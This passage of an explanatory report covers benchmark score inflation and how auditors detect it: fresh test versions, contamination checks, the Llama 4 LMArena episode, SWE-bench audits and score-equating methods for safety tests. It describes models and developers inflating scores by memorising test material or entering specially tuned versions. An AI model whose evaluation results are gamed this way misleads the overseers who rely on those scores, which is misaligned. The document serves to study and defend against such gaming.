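Suppose every picture is either clear or unclear. In the long run, 90% of workers select a clear picture and 60% select an unclear one. The original test has 800 clear pictures and 200 unclear ones, while the Flickr pool has 300 clear and 700 unclear. Ten workers look at each picture, and the researchers match pictures from the two sets that exactly eight workers selected.

| | Original test | Flickr pool |
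|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures with 8 of 10 votes | 155 | 58 |
| Unclear pictures with 8 of 10 votes | 24 | 85 |
| Measured selection frequency | 80% | 80% |
| True selection frequency | 86% | 72% |

The two groups look identical to the researchers, but most of the matched Flickr pictures are unclear. If a classifier gets 80% of clear pictures and 50% of unclear ones right, it will score 76% on the original group and 62% on the new one, a 14-point gap without any overfitting. Collecting more votes would reduce the gap, to about 7 points for pictures that 32 of 40 workers selected.

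This is regression to the mean, which also affected the Chicago retests. It can't be detected from the original votes, because the researchers used those votes to make the two groups look alike, so Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new workers to judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new test was harder than intended. Both figures were higher than in 2019, perhaps because Engstrom's team paid workers more and accepted only those with a good record.

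They then estimated what the gap would have been if the true selection frequencies had matched. Giving more weight to the clearer new pictures reduced the gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. But even 40 votes leave some noise, so this correction was too small. A standard statistical adjustment for the remaining noise gave a gap of 4.6 points, and a more detailed model of the noise gave 3.6, with a margin of error of 1.5.

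When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching on the original data with five votes per picture instead of ten, the gap grew from about 12 points to 14, as expected if noise was causing it.

The correction also changes how the classifiers compare. Each extra point on the old test now goes with 1.01 extra points on the new one, with a margin of error of 0.09. Better classifiers keep their lead but don't clearly extend it, and the data can't rule out mild overfitting. The data also can't show how much of the remaining 3.6 points comes from adaptivity rather than other differences between the pictures.

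One such difference is the share of pictures that show more than one object, which matters because the test accepts only one label. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested 315 classifiers and found that the gap shrank substantially when they gave credit for every valid label. They cite an earlier estimate that 30.0% of the original pictures and 34.4% of the new ones have several valid labels. That 4.4-point difference could not by itself explain a gap of nearly 12 points. This explanation may also overlap with the matching bias, so the two effects can't simply be added.

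### Kaggle: isolating the effect of reuse

Competitions on the website Kaggle test adaptivity more cleanly. Kaggle splits each competition's test set in two, usually at random. Competitors submit answers for the whole set without knowing which questions are in which part. They see their score on the public part throughout the competition, but the final ranking depends on the private part. A random split makes the distribution term zero, so any gap between the two scores comes from adaptivity or chance.

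*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) covers 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each (one had over 35,000). Public and private scores generally agreed closely. Even among the top submissions, any overfitting was usually less than one percentage point of accuracy.

Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger gaps, but these probably had other causes. One had a split that wasn't properly random, three had a public or private part of about 200 examples or fewer, and the fifth had data from only seven people. The researchers suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting, far more than a safety test with a few hundred prompts would provide.

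Competitors may have overfitted slightly, since gaps too large to be chance were more common among the top submissions. But the study contradicts the belief that heavy reuse must ruin a test, and Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why it need not. Researchers may mostly look at whether a new classifier beats the current best, which tells them little about the individual test pictures. Classifiers trained by similar methods may also be so alike that few outscore the others by luck.

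Kaggle competitors could see the questions and their overall score, but not the correct answers. The results are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a developer trains a model on the answers.

### What carried over to language models

That limit matters more for language models. ImageNet classifiers generally learned from a fixed set of pictures separate from the test. An outside evaluator often can't tell whether a language model's training data included the test questions. Such contamination can inflate a score much more directly than choosing between classifiers by their test results does.

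Training on material similar to the test can also disturb model rankings, which had been stable for images. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems notes that a worse model may come out ahead because its training included more of this material. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that language tests rank models in contradictory ways even when the tests are meant to measure similar skills. They propose giving every model the same extra training for the test before comparing them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it measures what a model could learn to do, whereas a safety test usually needs to show how the released model behaves.

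Even a stable ranking doesn't show that two tests measure the same thing. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), which compares tests written in several languages with translated ones, points out that strong models tend to do well on many tests. Models could therefore keep the same order on a test of something rather different.

The warning about absolute scores also applies to language models. Researchers can often rely on rankings to tell which of two classifiers is better. But a release rule, such as requiring a 95% refusal rate, depends on the score itself, and on ImageNet the score changed by 14 points depending on which correctly labelled pictures the researchers chose.

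## Language models, 2023 to 2026: fresh versions of public capability tests

Contamination is a greater concern for language models than it was for image classifiers, because developers train language models on much of the web. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways it can happen. A web crawler may copy the test itself, or it may copy public material that the test's creators used, such as Wikipedia articles. A company may also store the questions that an evaluator sends to its model over the internet, and train a later model on them. By September 2024, the developers of only 9 of 30 flagship models had released their training data or published adequate figures on how much of it overlapped with the tests whose results they reported.

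Developers also train models on text written by other models, which can contain altered test questions. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found reworded versions of 12.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, in a training set generated by GPT-3.5.

### GSM1k: rebuilding a school mathematics test

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school-level word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to check whether models' scores on GSM8K were inflated (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

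Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that took as many steps. Writers were not allowed to use language models, which might have repeated old problems. A second person then solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. This and a final quality check reduced 2,108 drafts to 1,375. The researchers dropped another 170 so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with big numbers.

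Selecting problems by the size of their answers avoids the bias that made the new ImageNet test too hard, since an answer's size is known exactly while the votes on a picture are noisy. But the number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty, so the researchers made three more checks:

- People who tried to spot one new problem among four old ones succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
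- In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.36 new problems or 4.07 old ones.
- Two models whose training data was older than GSM8K, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, did about equally well on both tests.

These checks make a large difference in difficulty unlikely, but they could have missed a small one. The 14 people's results varied by about one problem each, so a difference of 0.29 could easily be due to chance. The two older models were weak at mathematics and probably solved few problems on either test.

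The researchers tested the models between April and July 2024. The largest audit gap was 8 percentage points.

| Pattern | Models |
|---|---|
| Gap in almost every version and size | Phi (Microsoft), Mistral except Mistral Large |
| Same pattern, but weaker | Yi, Xwin, Gemma, CodeLlama |
| Little or no gap | GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral Large |

For a model that solves about half the problems, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 4 points in either direction. A small gap in one model is therefore weak evidence of inflation, but the same gap in one version after another is hard to explain by chance.

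Inflation differed between developers and sometimes between models from the same company. Google's Gemini models showed little or none, while its smaller Gemma models showed some. Subtracting the same amount from every score would therefore not correct them. A model that scored 8 points higher on the old test than on the fresh one could also outrank a better model whose old score was not inflated. In contrast, nearly all the image classifiers had kept their ranks when retested.

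The models with inflated scores could still do arithmetic. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved over half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and by June 2024 the best had reported scores above 95% on GSM8K. School arithmetic is now too easy to separate leading models, so developers compare them on harder tasks, such as fixing bugs in real software.

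### Why a strong model may show no gap

The leading models may have shown no gap because their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data, or because the models could solve new problems anyway. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have protected only its largest model from contamination.

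Some simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a model can solve a share $a$ of new problems, and remembers the answers to a random share $m$ of the old ones. Memory only helps with problems it would otherwise get wrong, so the gap is

$$G = m\,(1-a)$$

If a model has memorized 20% of the old test's answers and can solve half of all new problems, it scores 10 points higher on the old test than on a fresh one. If it can solve 95% of new problems, the gap is only 1 point, although the contamination is just as bad. A small gap therefore suggests that a strong model's score is roughly right, but it is weak evidence that the developer kept the test out of training.

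Faulty questions can also hide inflation. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, estimate that about 5% of GSM8K questions are invalid, for example because they are ambiguous or have the wrong official answer. GSM1k probably has fewer invalid questions, because its makers threw out every problem on which two people disagreed. A model with no contamination might therefore score a few points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K, as some Claude models did, and a model whose GSM8K score is inflated by a few points might score the same on both.

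Faults in a test matter most near the top of the scale, where models make few real mistakes. When reviewers revised GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second-highest in one comparison.

Truong and colleagues look for such faults by checking whether models that do well on the whole test also tend to do well on each question. If stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to get a question wrong, an expert should examine it. Across nine tests, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the questions that such checks flagged. An auditor could use the same method on a new test if enough models had taken it.

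### Did the models remember the old questions?

If memory caused the gaps, models with larger gaps should find the text of GSM8K more familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text, so researchers can measure familiarity as

$$\ell = \frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is a piece of the question, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it and $c$ is the number of characters. A higher value means the model is more likely to produce the question word for word.

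Zhang, Da and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.36 between this measure and the gap. (Their abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would mean a stronger link.) Memorization probably explains part of the inflation, but some models don't fit the pattern.

The Llemma models assigned high probability to the text of GSM8K problems but had almost no gap. Their developers had published the training data and found only a few GSM8K problems in it. A version of Mistral trained for mathematics had one of the largest gaps, even though it assigned relatively low probability to the same text. Its developers had used a second model to grade its reasoning step by step, and Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that this grader passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems.

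Some developers may also have trained their models on similar problems or tuned them to the test. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard scored substantially lower on the new test, and the researchers concluded that these models were "primarily gaming" GSM8K. The drops are evidence that the models' GSM8K scores were inflated, but they can't show that the developers intended this.

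### Newer, reworded and shuffled questions

Writing a matched test is expensive, so researchers have tried cheaper designs. One is to test a model on questions published after its training data ended. OpenAI had reported strong results for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and claimed that there was no contamination. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues cite a later informal test, posted on social media, in which GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. This result suggests that GPT-4 had memorized the older problems, although the recent ones may also have been harder.

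This design only works for a while, because the next model will have newer training data. Some test makers add new questions regularly, but then it is hard to tell whether a change in scores comes from the models or the questions.

Another method is to reword the old questions. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, gave two small models about 600 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC test. For each one, a model from a different company reworded the questions but left the answer options unchanged. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points.

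The fall could mean that the models had memorised the original wording, or that they cope badly with unusual phrasing. Some of the rewritten questions had also lost or gained information, which may have contributed. Including a model that had never seen the test would have helped separate these explanations, but the study didn't do this.

Retesting on reworded questions can also miss serious contamination. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on reworded GSM8K test questions, and its score on the original questions rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. A model that had memorised the original questions might likewise do well on reworded ones.

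Developers often check their training data for test questions by searching for long stretches of text that appear in both, such as 50 matching characters in a row. This kind of check missed the reworded questions in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

A third method needs no new questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests for signs that a model has memorised the order of questions in the published file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability than other orders.

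They split the file into blocks of consecutive questions and calculated, for each block,

$$s = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{shuffled orders})$$

Without contamination, $s$ should average about zero. If it is clearly positive across many blocks, the model has probably trained on the file. Unlike a drop in accuracy, this result doesn't depend on how hard the questions are.

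To test the method, Oren and colleagues trained a small model on ordinary text mixed with ten test files. The method detected all seven files included at least ten times, but none of the three included only once. In further trials, it became reliable once a file appeared about four times.

They then examined four public models, plus a control model trained only on medical papers. Of 38 comparisons, the only strong signal outside a special analysis of a large test collection was for Mistral 7B on ARC's easier questions. The researchers treated it cautiously because, even with no contamination anywhere, there was about a 4% chance of at least one result this extreme.

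Navarro Carranza found his largest drop, 10 points, for a later version of Mistral 7B on the easier ARC questions. This may be a coincidence, because the two studies used different parts of ARC. On GSM8K, the order test found no sign of contamination in Mistral 7B, even though the Mistral family generally lost points on GSM1k. These two results are compatible because the order test detects only copies of the published file, while a new test can also reveal inflation from similar or reworded problems.

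The order test also requires the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which a company may not provide. A developer that wanted to hide contamination could shuffle the questions before training.

### Llama 4: testing a different version of the model

Fresh questions don't help if the developer enters a special version of its model. On the website LMArena, visitors write their own requests, compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", in an announcement that Willison reproduced on his blog. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

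The version of Llama 4 that the public could download behaved differently from the experimental version. LMArena released more than 2,000 comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) noted that the experimental model wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). AI News reported that when LMArena scored the public version, that version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

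Contamination can't explain this gap, because visitors to LMArena were constantly writing new requests. Meta had submitted a specially prepared version of its model, much as European carmakers taped over the seams of test cars. LMArena found the gap by testing the version Meta released.

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised models. It also noted that Meta had labelled its entry "experimental" but had not said on the leaderboard that the result didn't apply to the public model. LMArena then tightened its rules.

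Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times as he was leaving the company that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His account is important because he was a senior insider and it suggests that the practice went beyond LMArena. In the published remarks, he didn't identify the other tests or say how much the scores changed.

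### SWE-bench Verified: contamination and faulty tests together

SWE-bench measures whether a model can fix faults in real software. Each task comes from a problem that programmers have already solved in a public project. The model sees a description of the problem and the old code, and writes a fix. Automated tests, which the model can't see, then check whether the fix works.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a reviewed set of 500 tasks, in August 2024. Developers used scores on it to advertise their models, but OpenAI also used software tasks to judge risk, so a high score was also a warning for its safety team. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes such tasks as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for models that can act on their own.

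OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the automated tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function name missing from the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

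If nobody could solve those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%, even if every other task were sound. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned an option that the tests required but the task description did not mention. The model had apparently memorized the option from the software's release notes.

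The company then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. This is strong evidence that each model had trained on some of the material, but it doesn't show how much that training raised each model's score.

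Contamination and faulty tests can partly cancel out. Suppose two models can each solve 90% of the 418 tasks that the audit didn't find faulty. Neither can solve the 82 faulty tasks without having seen the answers, but one has memorized the answers to 31 of them.

| | Model without memory | Model with memory |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.2% | 81.4% |
| New tasks without faults | 90.0% | 90.0% |
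| Audit gap, if a high score is favourable | −14.8 | −8.6 |

The second model's official score is inflated by 6.2 points, but its audit gap is negative because the faulty tests lowered its score more than memory raised it. The inflation is visible only when the two models are compared. If a safety team treats a low score as the favourable result, the signs reverse and both models look safer on the official test than they should.

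OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that others do the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* noted a possible strategic motive, since contaminated tests can make rivals look better. But OpenAI published evidence against its own model too, and outsiders can check its examples against the public tasks.

### SWE-bench Pro: faults in the replacement

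OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a newer test with longer tasks. In its own check, OpenAI had found less contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and read the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. This process found 200 broken tasks. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 broken.

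The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, the model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200, it must have passed at least 56.

Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their automated tests accept incomplete work. The engineers thought this was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, or about 69. Even if the model passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 36 broken tasks whose main fault was something else. It may have guessed the missing requirements or remembered the original fixes, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

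Broken tasks in an audit test can also create a gap that looks like inflation. Suppose a model solves 90% of sound tasks and no broken ones. If 5% of the official tasks and 30% of the audit tasks are broken, it will score 85.5% on the official test and 63% on the audit. The gap is 22.5 points, although neither memorization nor special preparation contributed to it.

An audit's choice of tasks also affects which faults it finds. The February audit covered only tasks that a model had often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject correct work and miss tests that accept incomplete work. The July audit screened the whole public set, including tasks that models had passed, and found both kinds of fault.

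## Making two tests comparable: equating and its use in AI evaluation since 2024

A harder audit test lowers a model's score whether or not the official score was inflated. Test makers therefore make a new test as similar to the old one as possible, then measure any remaining difference in difficulty and adjust the scores for it. They call this adjustment *equating*. Exam boards need it because they use several versions of an exam so that later candidates don't benefit from knowing earlier questions (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating*, 2026).

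### Building the second form

A parallel form starts with a written specification. For a refusal test, this might require 100 requests, 20 on each of five kinds of harm, with a quarter of all requests set in a fictional scenario and a tenth written in languages other than English. It should also fix the model's settings and the rule for what counts as a refusal.

Writers then draft more questions than they need. Several models answer the drafts in a trial run. The test makers discard faulty questions and choose a final set that matches the official form in content and difficulty. Trial results are noisy, so using them to choose questions can make the new form harder than intended, as happened with the rebuilt ImageNet test. The test makers should check the final set with new answers that were not used in the selection.

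Someone who controls both forms can write all the questions at once and split them at random, as Kaggle usually does. An outside auditor usually has to imitate an existing test, which makes equating more important.

### When scores can be equated

Equating corrects for difficulty, so the two forms must measure the same thing. This condition is hard for safety tests to meet. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for common patterns in models' results on eight safety tests, a single scale explained only 47% of the variation. Three scales explained 77%, and two of them, strictness in refusing and truthfulness, were almost unrelated. A formula could still convert a truthfulness score into a refusal score, but the result would be meaningless.

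Test-takers also should not care which form they get, so the forms must be equally reliable as well as equally hard on average. Suppose a model would refuse 93% of a certain kind of request, and its developer has to show a refusal rate of at least 95%. On a form with 100 requests, the model has about a 29% chance of passing by luck. With 1,000 requests, the chance is below 1%, so the developer would much prefer the short form.

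Two more conditions concern the conversion itself. Converting a score to the other form's scale and back should return the original score, and the conversion should be the same whichever group of test-takers supplied the data. No real pair of forms meets all these conditions exactly, and forms that were interchangeable in every respect would not need equating.

### Three ways to convert a score

In the simplest design, the auditor gives both forms to a *reference panel*, a group of models that could not have been trained on either one. The auditor then uses the panel's results to convert an audit score $y$ into its equivalent $e(y)$ on the official scale.

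*Mean equating* adds the difference between the panel's two averages:

$$e(y) = y + (\mu_O - \mu_A)$$

Here $\mu_O$ is the panel's average on the official form and $\mu_A$ its average on the audit form. *Linear equating* also allows for one form spreading scores more widely than the other:

$$e(y) = \mu_O + \frac{\sigma_O}{\sigma_A}\,(y - \mu_A)$$

where $\sigma_O$ and $\sigma_A$ are the standard deviations. *Equipercentile equating* matches ranks instead. If 70% of test-takers score 79 or less on the audit form, then 79 converts to the official score that 70% of them do not exceed:

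$$e(y) = F_O^{-1}\big(F_A(y)\big)$$

Here $F_O$ and $F_A$ give the share of test-takers at or below each score. This method can follow a curved relationship between the forms, but it needs many test-takers. In a panel of eight models, each model accounts for an eighth of the distribution.

Whichever method the auditor uses, the audit gap becomes $G = d\,(S_{\text{official}} - e(S_{\text{audit}}))$, with $d$ as before.

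### A worked example

Suppose a panel of eight models averages 80 on the official form, with a standard deviation of 8, and 74 on the audit form, with a standard deviation of 10. The audited model scores 92 on the official form and 79 on the audit form, a raw gap of 13 points.

Mean equating turns the 79 into 85 and leaves a gap of 7. Linear equating gives

$$e(79) = 80 + \frac{8}{10}\,(79 - 74) = 84$$

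and a gap of 8. On this estimate, the harder audit form accounts for 5 of the 13 points. The conversion also works in reverse: an official score of 92 equals 89 on the audit scale, which is 10 points above 79, and 10 audit points are worth 8 official ones.

The panel models will not all lie exactly on the line. If they typically miss it by $s = 3$ points, the 95% prediction interval for another model's official score extends on either side by

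$$t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(y-\mu_A)^2}{(n-1)\,\sigma_A^2}} = 2.45 \times 3 \times \sqrt{1 + 0.125 + 0.036} \approx 7.9$$

where $n$ is the number of panel models and $t$ is the multiplier for 95% confidence with so small a panel. The gap of 8 therefore barely stands out. If the model's official score were not inflated at all, a gap this large in one direction or the other would still occur about one time in 20.

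The calculation is approximate. The interval formula is meant for a regression line, which is slightly flatter than the equating line and predicts 83.75 instead of 84. The formula also assumes that errors are normally distributed and equally large all along the scale, that the panel models are independent of one another, and that the audited model's score would fall about as far from the line as theirs do.

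Most of the uncertainty comes from the scatter of individual models around the line, which is 3 points. The line's position is also uncertain by about 1.2 points because only eight models determine it. This second uncertainty is called the *linking error*. A larger panel reduces the linking error but not the scatter. Thirty models would narrow the interval to about 6.3 points either way, and no panel could narrow it below 5.9. Longer forms would help more because chance would affect each score less. Linking error still matters when an auditor tests many models with one panel, because it tends to push all their gaps in the same direction and averaging the gaps won't remove it.

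### Difficulty question by question

Linear equating treats a point as worth the same everywhere on the scale, which is wrong near the top, where scores have little room to rise. The *Rasch model* avoids this. Like the model that Recht and colleagues used for pictures, it depends on the difference between a test-taker's ability $\theta$ and a question's difficulty $b$:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

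Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) applies it to language models. On a refusal test, "ability" means the tendency to refuse.

The choice of method can change the verdict. Recall the invented model that refused 96% of the official requests and 85% of the new ones. Suppose a panel of more compliant models refuses 60% of the official requests and 50% of the new ones. Mean equating adds 10 points to the 85 and leaves a gap of only 1. Under the Rasch model, if the requests on each form are about equally hard, the new ones are harder by

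$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} - \ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} \approx 0.41$$

This would reduce a refusal rate of 96% only to about 94%, so the gap is 9 points.

The Rasch model also assumes that all questions separate strong test-takers from weak ones equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected this assumption for all eight of their safety tests, on which the sharpness of questions varied roughly tenfold. They used a richer model that estimates each question's sharpness.

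Richer statistical models have a drawback for release rules. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out that they can assign different abilities to two AI models with the same number of right answers, depending on which questions each got right. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that 23% to 31% of more than 3,000 AI models moved by over ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy. Ten places is a small move in a list that long. But if a rule demands a 95% refusal rate, an auditor who works with abilities must still convert the result back into a rate.

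### Common questions or common models

Two forms must be connected in some way to separate their difficulty from the ability of those who take them. Vařejková and colleagues describe the first three designs in the table, and the worked example uses the fourth.

| Design | What connects the forms | Weak point in an AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent groups | Two equally able groups take one form each | There are few models to divide into matching groups |
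| Common questions | Both forms contain some of the same questions | New models may have trained on those questions |
| Background scores | Other results show how the two groups differ | The other results may be inflated too |
| Common test-takers | One group takes both forms | The group may be small or unlike the audited model |

Exam boards often equate two tests using questions that appear in both, but in an audit these shared questions can hide score inflation. Suppose a group of new models has trained on the official form. They pass 80% of the questions it shares with the audit form, but only 60% of the other audit questions, which are equally hard and unfamiliar to them. An auditor who takes the 80% as a measure of their ability will conclude that the unfamiliar questions are harder and raise the audit scores to compensate, which removes the evidence of inflation. Coaching on repeated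 questions creates the same problem in schools.

A panel of older models can help check whether the official and fresh forms are equally difficult. If a model's training ended before anyone wrote the official questions, it can't have trained on them, so any difference between its two scores comes from the forms or from chance. The GSM1k paper used two older models to check its new problems this way.

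The panel's training data matters as much as the audited model's. Suppose contamination had raised the panel's official average in the worked example from 76 to 80. Mean equating would then add 6 points to every audit score instead of the correct 2, hiding 4 points of inflation in any model the auditor tested.

### Linking tests at scale

Researchers have linked language tests through common models, though usually to save computing time. Li and colleagues divided large tests into blocks of at least 100 questions and estimated the difficulties in each block separately. They then used the models that had answered every block to join the blocks, matching averages and standard deviations much as linear equating does. The difficulties worked reasonably well for newer models and for model families left out of the calculation. This is encouraging for audits, which also apply difficulties estimated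 from one group of models to a different model.

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, address a related problem. Developers test each new model on whichever tests exist at the time, so scores from different years are hard to compare. Their method selects up to a few hundred representative questions, called anchors, from each test and keeps their estimated difficulties fixed. When a new test is added, the method estimates the difficulties of its questions on the existing scale, so older models don't need to be retested. With 100 anchors per test, the method predicted models' scores on the full tests to within 2 to 3 percentage points on average and largely preserved their ranking.

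In an audit, an average error of 2 to 3 points leaves wide uncertainty about a single model's score. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an average error of 2.5 points implies a 95% interval of about 6 points either way. Anchors are also questions that the tests share, and the ones in this study came from public tests such as GSM8K. The longer a public anchor stays in use, the greater the chance that a new model has trained on it.

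### An anchor set for safety prompts

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, built calibrated anchors for four kinds of behaviour, including refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. They made test prompts by combining plain requests with techniques that make them harder to handle correctly, such as role-play. Nine reference models answered every prompt 40 times. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one of the nine passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, because it is hard to estimate the difficulty of a prompt that every model always passes or always fails. They then estimated the difficulties with the Rasch model and held them fixed for new models.

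This method is close to what a safety auditor needs. The repeated answers let an auditor separate a model's own randomness from real differences between prompts, and the scale lets them compare models that answered different prompts. However, the method assumes that the panel covers the range of the models under test, and an audit would also need a panel of models that haven't been trained on the prompts. Wang and colleagues also adopt the Rasch model's assumption that all prompts distinguish between models equally sharply, which failed on the refusal tests that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues examined.

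When a new model falls outside the panel's range, Wang and colleagues search for prompts that the model passes about half the time, then use the same nine reference models to place those prompts on the scale. This method becomes unreliable if the new model is far ahead of the panel. Suppose the new model passes a prompt half the time, but the best panel model passes it only 2% of the time. In 40 attempts, that panel model has a 45% chance of failing every time. If it does, the auditor learns only that the prompt is very hard.

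### Questions that favour one model family

A question can be easier for one family of models than for another, even when the models are equally able overall. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for such questions in five public tests, using models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They then rescored the models on the half of each test that least favoured particular families, keeping the same balance of topics and difficulty.

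The overall rankings hardly changed. But some pairs of models from different families had scored within one percentage point of each other, and in four of the five tests, 31% to 47% of these pairs swapped places. Typically only 11% to 25% did when the researchers chose equally short sets of questions at random. In the fifth test, swaps were no more common than with the random sets. No family benefited consistently, and the researchers looked for the kinds of question responsible but found no clear pattern.

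A panel of mostly Llama models could therefore give a slightly wrong conversion for a model from another family. The error could look like a small audit gap, though these results give no reason to expect a gap of 10 points. Auditors can check for this error by deriving a separate conversion for each family, if the panel has enough models from each.

### METR's two versions

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, reports a *time horizon* for each system. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the system completes in half of its attempts. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, August 2026) compares the seven systems in Costa's records that METR measured with both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its tests.

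Costa fitted a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so when the horizon on the old version doubled, the horizon on the new one was multiplied by about 2.3. If the versions differed by a constant factor, the new horizon would also have doubled. For two systems whose old horizons differ by a factor of 16, the fitted line implies a factor of about 28 on the new version. An analyst who found the conversion factor from the weaker system and applied it to the stronger one would underestimate the stronger system's new horizon by a factor of almost 1.8. Because a longer horizon is the less favourable result on a capability test, this mistake would create a positive audit gap even if the system had behaved identically on both versions.

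The result comes from a single-author preprint that tested seven systems. When Costa left out one system at a time, the slope stayed between 1.13 and 1.28, so the result does not depend on any one system. But a comparison this small could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a constant factor. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 systems. He recommends that test makers deliberately choose common systems across the whole range of scores whenever they revise a test.

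Costa also compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 1.31 in percentages but 0.98 in log-odds, the scale the Rasch model uses. Whether two tests differ by a constant shift therefore depends partly on the scale used for the scores.

### Too few models, and too closely related

Statistical methods for exams usually rely on thousands of pupils. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 cases based on language-model tests. They found that the estimation methods fast enough for large tests could give unreliable estimates of question difficulty and unreliable model rankings when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly spread. Habba and colleagues found that 25 reference models were enough for MMLU,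 but they needed about 100 for reliable results on a mixed set of six tests.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and checked whether the 25 questions that were sharpest for one half were still sharp for the other. On HarmBench, the questions kept only 38% of their estimated sharpness, but this rose to 76% when the researchers used a method that pulls extreme estimates towards plausible values.

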